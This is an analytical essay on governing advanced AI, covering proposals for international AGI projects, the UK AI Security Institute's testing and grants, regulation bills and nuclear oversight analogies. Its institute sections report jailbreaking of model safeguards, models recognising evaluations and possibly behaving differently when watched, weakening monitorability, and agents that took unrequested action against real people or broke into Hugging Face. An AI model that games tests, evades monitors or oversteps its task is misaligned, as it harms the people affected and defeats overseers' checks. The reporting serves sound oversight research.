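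The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT gradually gave up running the system. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control of a valuable technology when it benefits from doing so. It is also a rare case of a government stopping a leading company from going ahead alone, though AT&T did not yet have a global satellite business to lose. It offers much less evidence about safety, since its members wanted satellites in orbit as soon as possible and never had to hold back a working one because it might be dangerous.

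### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill based a proposal for Forethought on this history in January 2026, with a draft treaty. The Five Eyes countries would found "Intelsat for AGI" together with the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI.

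Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training, to train a model outside the project without its approval. Approval would require oversight to verify that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. Countries that kept to the limit without joining would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit.

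The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

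Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model. If every share carries a vote, the nine founders together have 67%, just over the two-thirds required. If even one other founder objects, the United States will probably need votes from countries outside the founding group. But if companies have bought the entire 23% and the rules count only shares that can vote, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds mark by itself. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree, so the founders' consent is the more dependable limit on American power.

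Under the draft treaty, the United States could order a larger training run on its own, because starting one is not on the list of major decisions. The project's safety policy could forbid such a run, but that would take a two-thirds vote. This is a serious gap, since the plan's main purpose is to let the developer slow down.

As with Intelsat, the arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The Americans accepted such a deal in 1964 partly because they expected their technological lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to give up influence later. If AGI made the United States far more powerful, its partners would have much less leverage when negotiating the replacement than they had when negotiating the original agreement.

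MacAskill later proposed a narrower monopoly in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He argues that a ban on all large training runs outside the project would block useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The project would have exclusive rights only to large runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or help create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He is most worried about automated AI research because it could turn a controllable system into an uncontrollable one very quickly.

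Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change. MacAskill's examples include systems that forecast events, analyse policies or find treaties that would benefit both sides. Companies would have less reason to oppose a monopoly that left them most of their business, and other countries would have less reason to race.

The two kinds of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that is good at writing software in general can probably write the software that trains other models, and a buyer might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. MacAskill thinks inspectors could enforce the distinction because few companies can afford training runs of this size. He compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which courts enforce without a complete definition of fraud, but he accepts that the problem might still be too hard.

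Intelsat for AGI would pay profits to its shareholders, so it would not count as a public-interest institution in the sense used here. MacAskill includes the profits to raise money and win over the private sector. Governments would hold most of the shares, but they too would earn more if the project sold more AI.

### A world monopoly and an allied partnership

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, would be stricter. Governments would outlaw training runs above roughly 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium. By Belfield's estimate, training GPT-4 had already taken 20 times as many operations. Cloud companies would block runs above the limit, and members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not comply.

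MAGIC would start in its single facility with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them so that people could understand them and predict their limits. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe, and would stop if it could not prove this. Its first products would probably be narrow scientific tools, and all members would share the benefits.

Of the shared AGI projects considered here, this proposal has the clearest claim to putting safety first. It would also require the most from governments, and Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to it. They acknowledge that more efficient training methods would let people build dangerous models below the limit, so members would have to keep lowering it. Inspectors would then have to monitor more and more ordinary computers.

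In 2024, Belfield proposed an alternative, a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies that paid different amounts and got different levels of access to the technology. As with the F-35, the American government would make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave but would probably have no vote.

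The partnership would begin with one pilot training run and expand only if that went well. It would later absorb other frontier projects, partly by getting priority access to the best chips, and finally seek agreements with rivals. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founding democracies; others can buy shares | Open to all countries | The United States, allies and companies |
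| Who builds the AI | Companies under contract | Scientists in one secure facility | Governments and companies together |
| Large training runs elsewhere | Need approval | Illegal | Allowed at first, absorbed later |
| China | Can join, but not as a founder | Could help lead it | Outside, with agreements later |
| Who benefits financially | Shareholders | Member countries | Companies and member governments |

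Belfield ranked a private project, a national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and avoiding misuse. It came second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, but they show the appeal and main weakness of these plans quite well.

### The case for a single project

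Advocates of centralising AGI development argue roughly as follows:

1. Several companies have similar capabilities, so any of them that slows down risks losing its place.
2. Companies that merged would no longer have to race one another.
3. The merged project would have more talent and compute than anyone outside it, and therefore a long lead.
4. It could use that lead to pause whenever it found a safety problem.
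5. One well-guarded project would be easier to protect from thieves than several ordinary companies.
6. Control by several governments would keep any one of them from misusing the AI.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”* that a merged project could put the best people on the same system. At present, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each work for only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model. Brundage compares this to a world in which one person has to design each building alone.

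The argument works only if the companies really merge. Even a complete merger of Western companies would leave out China, unless it chose to join. The remaining contest might also be more hostile. In the race model described earlier, halving the number of teams has no benefit if each team fears the other's success twice as much.

Getting a long lead may also mean developing AI faster. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it to have a developer that can stop and start. This is risky because the faster progress would come first, and the pause would depend on the people in charge at the time.

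Those people might not want to pause. They would have spent a great deal of public money and would hear constantly about foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests how to make a halt more likely in a project run by the US government alone, without endorsing such a project:

- Agree in advance on the dangers that would stop development, and let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause.
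- Give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a new training run.
- Keep the team that measures risk separate from the team that manages it.
- Offer staff a protected way to object, with someone else to speak for them so that they can stay anonymous.

An international project would need the same powers. The expert board would fill the gap in MacAskill's treaty. The Centre for Future Generations would give its expert panels a weaker, purely advisory role.

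The security argument is stronger. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. But proper defences might require staff to work in windowless rooms without their phones, accept investigations of their finances and private lives, and get permission to travel. Many good researchers would refuse. A thief who broke into the shared project would also get the most advanced AI in the world, whereas a thief today might get only one company's version. Brundage proposes limiting the damage by dividing the secrets among teams, but he worries that this could make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

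### Power and excluded rivals

Whether centralising would concentrate power depends on the alternative. Compared with an AGI project run by the American government alone, a project with eight other founders clearly spreads control, since any four of them could block a major decision under MacAskill's rules. But it would put far more power in one place than leaving AGI to several well-regulated private companies. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project over both alternatives, though the concentration of power is one of his main hesitations.

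A monopoly would also remove some protections that competition provides. Customers and researchers can compare companies' models, and an employee who thinks one company is reckless can join another or go to the press from a new job. If there were only one project, the only other employer in the field might be a foreign rival. The project's errors would also spread further. Hausenloy and colleagues share Bengio's worry that a single centre would be less efficient, and suggest a small network of laboratories like his as a possible remedy.

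A joint project could alarm the rivals it left out, as a network of guardian labs might. Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten them less than a purely American one, because a president could not easily hide plans for a surprise attack from several partner governments and companies. The partners could also share redacted risk assessments with an adversary. This reasoning is plausible for a surprise attack but less reassuring about slower uses of power, such as cutting a country off from AI trade, which MacAskill's treaty would openly allow.

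Including rivals would reduce this danger but make the project harder to secure and slower to make decisions. Intelsat's American founders kept the United Nations out of the talks partly because they expected the Soviet Union to delay the negotiations. MAGIC would let many countries join the ban but admit far fewer to the most sensitive research. China would then have to accept a ban on its own frontier projects without full access to the one remaining project.

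### Whether governments could set one up

Some campaigners for a binding treaty on AI consider a shared laboratory a distraction. They argue that governments might realistically found a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but that unless those companies paused, it would stay two or three generations behind them and do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of the companies would help, they say, but they don't expect the heads of those companies to give up control. They would rather have governments first agree on things that no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

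This is a good objection to a European competitor justified on safety grounds, but a weaker one to a laboratory devoted to safety research. These campaigners assume the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI safe, a laboratory could still make useful discoveries with models a generation old, although some problems may appear only in the newest ones. A treaty would also need the consent of the same rival governments, even if it required less of the companies.

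Brundage had already explained the lack of progress differently. He thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has produced a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. He suggests that a small group start with security, which all of them need. Several companies might share a guarded site and its power supply while keeping their chips separate, or jointly press chip makers for better protection against theft. They would then work together on safety, and pool their most advanced capabilities only after their cooperation on security and safety was working well.

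The early steps partly answer the objection, because each could benefit the companies even without the full merger. A plan might also suddenly become feasible. MacAskill wrote his draft treaty in case an event changed political opinion so quickly that leaders had to improvise. An international project designed in a few weeks without such preparation would probably be worse.

The last step is still the hardest, because a company that pooled its best methods would give up its lead. Belfield expected buying out the leading companies at market prices to cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them to meet fierce legal and political resistance, so he wanted companies to keep profiting from the joint project. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its managers would also have to persuade public shareholders that a stake in the project was worth more than the company they had just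 bought into.

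## State institutes that test models and fund research

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It usually can't forbid anything, whereas a regulator can demand records, fine a company or ban a product. It also builds only tests, not an AI system to rival or fight the companies' own, as a guardian lab would. Testing institutes already exist while shared laboratories are still plans, partly because a government can test a company's model without asking any shareholder to give up a stake.

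### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is one of the largest. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them saying that the pace of AI surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. That November he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

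By May 2026 the institute had £360 million in government funding and roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power. Companies share their models with it voluntarily and don't tell it how they trained them. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and later that year it and its American counterpart jointly examined one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days later. Companies benefit because skilled people look for flaws in their products at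 public expense.

### What a test consists of

Some tests examine a model's safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. A team asks for something the model should not provide, such as help with a biological weapon, and if the model refuses, the team keeps trying with automated tools. In spring 2026, the testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

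According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Other tests measure what a model can do if its safeguards fail. For cyberattacks, the institute uses a "range", a simulated computer network built by experts. The testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it a goal and record whether it succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. The institute also studies whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, and whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

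When a test reveals a problem, the testers tell the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. The institute also warns Britain's security agencies and publishes some of its work, but it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting answers. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

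### What the institute found in December 2026

In April, Mythos had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. A security firm helped to build it, the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

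| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold out much longer.

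Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the bigger uncertainty is how closely one simulated network resembles real ones. Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the attacks, and a setup error initially gave the models more access than the designers intended. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

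OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute said its results supported that rating. OpenAI uses the term for a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Independent confirmation is useful to a bank or a government that has no reason to take OpenAI's word, though a public tester would add more by finding that a model was dangerous when its developer had called it safe.

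The second finding concerns monitorability, or how easily people can follow what a model is doing. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In May the institute predicted that this monitoring would become harder. By December, tests of unreleased models indicated that many of the properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

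Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because models notice when they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises 96% of tests. In 1,000 tests, the testers would see it misbehave about twice instead of 50 times. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour.

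The second result is a better argument for a public tester than the first. A company can measure its own models, but it rarely sees rivals' models before release and has little commercial reason to publicise that its products are getting harder to supervise.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds research, mainly through the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. In its first round, the fund received about 800 applications and awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each.

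Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Researchers could also get cloud computing, credits for using companies' models, and advice from the institute's alignment team. The computing may matter as much as the money, because mathematicians or cognitive scientists with good ideas about AI often have no way to test them on a large model.

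The backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, several charities and public research funders, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The companies' donations raise a question about independence, but the companies would benefit from the research even if they had no say in it, so sharing its cost is sensible.

The fund's main weakness is that it may not last. The institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Doctoral students in alignment need several years of funding, and universities will hesitate to hire professors in a field whose largest grants might be offered only once.

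### Institutes in other countries

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can deal with the leading companies under US law, but it was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. In October, Britain added £120 million to its own institute's funding, about 16 times as much, although it may spread the money over several years. President Trump's executive order on AI did not make testing compulsory. In June, Amodei argued that it should have, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

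Canada launched its institute in late 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It carries out and funds research but, like the British institute, can't stop a company from releasing a model. Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies.

Many of these institutes compare methods through an international network. In July 2025, members published a joint exercise on testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluations at the network's July 2026 meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Shared methods help a small institute avoid repeating a large one's mistakes, but the network has no power over companies and can't give Canada access to a model that a company has shared only with Britain.

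### Whether testing is enough

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said of the institute he created. Few people would disagree, but it takes more than an independent examiner to keep dangerous AI away from the public. Testing would be enough only if four things were true:

1. Testers have access to every model that might be dangerous.
2. They have the skill to find the dangers.
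3. They have time to find them before the model can do harm.
4. A bad result has consequences for what the developer does next.

The UK AI Security Institute can easily lose access to the models it tests. In early September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1, the first of its models that the institute did not get to test before release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

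The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister said access before release would continue, and by 10 November the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The interruption was short, and the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra just before it began. But Britain had no legal means of ending it, and a longer interruption would leave the institute studying models already released to the public.

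The institute has more technical skill than almost any other public body, but the science of testing models is immature. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Once a model solves a test range every time, the range can't show how much more the model can do, so the institute has to build another. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models beat it immediately.

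Testing can also cause harm. In August the institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents, so public ownership evidently did not protect the institute from this one.

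How much time testers need depends on the danger. The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take more than a week in sequence, so it must have run several at once. Parallel runs work for a simulated network, but they can't shorten a study of how people change after months of talking to a chatbot. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from a testing environment, so a pre-release test would not have stopped them.

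The last of the four premises is the weakest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it had rated the model "Critical". The rating did lead OpenAI to add safeguards, but the company itself decided whether they were good enough. The institute could report a problem to OpenAI, to ministers or to the public, but could do nothing more if OpenAI disagreed.

An institute's test results can usefully warn other people even if it has no power over the developer. After the Astra tests, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it later measured smaller gaps. A hospital that learns what a closed model can do today has some idea of what criminals may be able to download within a year, though the institute does not know whether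 open-weight models will match the most recent jumps.

### Proposals to give the results consequences

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It had not done so when Ritchie argued, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, that a government under Andy Burnham should. Burnham was prime minister by September 2026. A British law could keep a model off the British market but could not stop an American company from training it in the United States, so the American proposals matter more.

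In June, OpenAI proposed an outside evaluator that could not block a release, while Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the two plans, says that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including definitions of danger and organisations to carry out assessments, does not exist yet. Anthropic's plan would face much the same problem. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have money and access.

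In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined legislation for frontier companies with these main parts:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- The government can block risky training, and not only the release of a finished model.
- A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

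Compulsory testing would have prevented the gap in September, at least for American testers. Evaluators inside the company could see a model while it was still in development, and the waiting period would give them months instead of days. The power to block would give test results the consequences they now lack. The plan does not directly provide the necessary skill, and a government that can stop a training run needs better evidence than one that only gives advice. Amodei opposes a general pause.

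Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that protect it. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand a delay more easily than a smaller rival can, and a company that helps write a rule can shape it around its existing practices. The government would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked at Anthropic or its competitors.

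The cost argument is not very convincing if the rules cover only frontier companies, because a firm that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for tests. The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most, since it would give rivals time to catch up. Sacks's argument about who writes the details is stronger. The law's effect depends heavily on whether the company has to show that a model is safe or the government has to show that it is dangerous, and on who decides how much danger is too much. If Anthropic's lawyers draft those clauses, the law could require a lot of testing but rarely block a model. But companies now decide whether to submit a model and what to do about the result, which gives them more control than almost any law would.

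Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict companies far more than Amodei, whose plan lets development continue unless the government steps in. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September and Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

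Testing would still matter under the bill, because someone would have to decide which systems had the forbidden traits. An error could ban a useful medical system or let a dangerous system through. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. If that is right, the department would begin by fighting companies over existing products and have little time left for the systems that worry Sanders and Casar most.

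Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. To enforce it, testers would have to watch how a company's engineers and AI agents work from day to day, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear reactors, because examining a finished model may show little about who or what designed it.

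## What nuclear safety bodies show

Nuclear power has had resident inspectors, binding treaties and an industry watchdog for decades, so people who want stronger oversight of AI often ask for "a nuclear model". The phrase can refer to at least four different institutions, including one that was never created.

| Institution | Main task | Whom it oversees | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan authority (proposed 1946) | Own uranium and all dangerous plants | Every country | Punishment that no country could veto |
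| International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | Check that governments don't divert material to weapons | Governments | A report to the UN Security Council |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1975) | License and inspect plants | Plant operators | Closing a plant |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) | Grade plants by peer review | Its own members | Pressure from other chief executives and insurers |

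### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its UN representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. Most of the design came from a US government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They thought inspectors would struggle to police national plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. If the authority alone could legally run such plants, finding one in anybody else's hands would prove a violation.

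Baruch added that no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviets, who tested their own bomb in 1949.

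*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

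If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the plans for a single AGI project have a serious problem. MacAskill's draft treaty would leave China out of the founding group, and even MAGIC would ask China to stop its own frontier work while American companies are ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that a single failure can't prove that every such plan will fail. They also point out that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive, which is a reason to have a plan ready.

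### How the IAEA checks a country's accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much more modest powers. It doesn't own the world's uranium, and it can't enter a country without that country's consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors.

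An inspection regime works roughly like this:

1. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and updates the accounts when material moves.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory.
3. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If someone has broken a seal, the inspectors measure the contents again.
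4. If the government can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board of 35 countries can report it to the Security Council.

The agency works with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships out 7,900 and ends with 590. The amount missing is

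500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590 = 10 kilograms,

which is more than enough for a bomb. But if the plant can measure what passes through it only to within 1%, the error could be about 80 kilograms, and a gap of 10 means very little. At a plant like this, the agency has to rely heavily on cameras and on inspectors who are there while it runs. Accounting works better at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count.

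The IAEA also publishes safety standards for areas such as reactor design and emergency planning. It must follow them in its own operations, but governments decide whether to apply them to their power plants. The agency could not have ordered Japan to build a higher sea wall at Fukushima before the 2011 tsunami.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found none missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at the same site they had been visiting. The agency's members responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a stronger type of agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each country can still decline to sign it.

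The agency did much better in Iraq the second time. With powers from the Security Council, its inspectors dismantled the programme during the 1990s. In March 2003 they reported that they had found no evidence of its revival. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American investigators later confirmed that the inspectors were right.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency soon found through laboratory analysis that it had done so more than once. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had caught the false declaration, but it could not make the government stop.

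Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors had unusually close access and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond those limits. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. They could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

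These cases suggest that the inspectors are good at measuring what they can reach. They are much less reliable at finding secret sites without help from intelligence agencies or defectors, and they depend on powerful governments to act on what they report. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same weaknesses.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The IAEA surely deserves some of the credit for the lower number, but nobody can say how much, because countries had other reasons not to build bombs. Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, bombs were expensive, and countries that tried to build them risked sanctions or attack.

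### A regulator with the power to say no

A company that wants to run a reactor in the US has to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the national regulator, an analysis showing how the plant would cope with a list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. NRC engineers check the analysis, an independent committee of experts reviews it, and the public can ask for a hearing. The company bears the burden of proving that the plant is safe enough.

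Part of the analysis is multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing all cooling this way is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million a year. The NRC's guideline for the total chance of severe damage to a reactor's core, from all such routes, is one in 10,000 a year. The calculation is badly wrong if one event disables both pumps, much as the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out most of the backup generators.

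After licensing a plant, the NRC normally stations at least two resident inspectors there. They can go anywhere on the site without warning, attend the morning meetings and watch the control room. The NRC reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

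Hatz reports that some researchers want to apply this approach to AI. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below preset limits. This would settle who bears the burden of proof, which the proposals for compulsory testing leave partly open. But meeting the requirement honestly would be hard, because nobody has records of the ways a frontier model might deceive its supervisors that compare with a reactor engineer's records of how often pumps fail. If a regulator demanded a figure of one in 10,000 today, developers would probably supply one, but it would be a guess.

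### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave one public body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the jobs of both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and it held both until 1975. The AEC had no shareholders, but it wanted the industry to succeed, and it handled bad news much as a worried company might. In 1965 it chose not to publish an updated study of how much harm a reactor accident could do. At hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own staff and laboratories expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems. The AEC had played down those doubts in public.

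Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The split was partly motivated by safety, but after the 1973 oil shock the government also wanted an agency that would develop new sources of energy faster.

Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion helped less than reformers hoped. A presidential commission investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted. It found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Japan kept its main nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry. It replaced that agency with an independent one in 2012, after the Fukushima accident.

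The AEC is some of the best evidence that removing owners is not enough to put safety first. It is directly relevant to the European plan for a laboratory that would both improve competitiveness and pioneer trustworthy AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes a double mandate for its International AI Agency, which would spread access to AI and monitor compliance with safeguards. The IAEA has always had a similar mandate. Countries may join mainly for the benefits, so a purely restrictive agency might have few members. But a body that builds or promotes AI shouldn't be the only one that decides whether its AI is safe, so a guardian lab would need outside inspectors as much as a company does.

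### INPO and the fear of a neighbour's accident

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but nobody had made sure that other plants learned from it.

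INPO collects reports of such events and sends the lessons to all its members. About every two years, it also sends a team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other companies' plants, to each plant to watch the staff work for roughly two weeks. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, chief executives see how their plants compare with the others. The grades are kept from the public, but the industry's insurer sees them and considers them when setting premiums.

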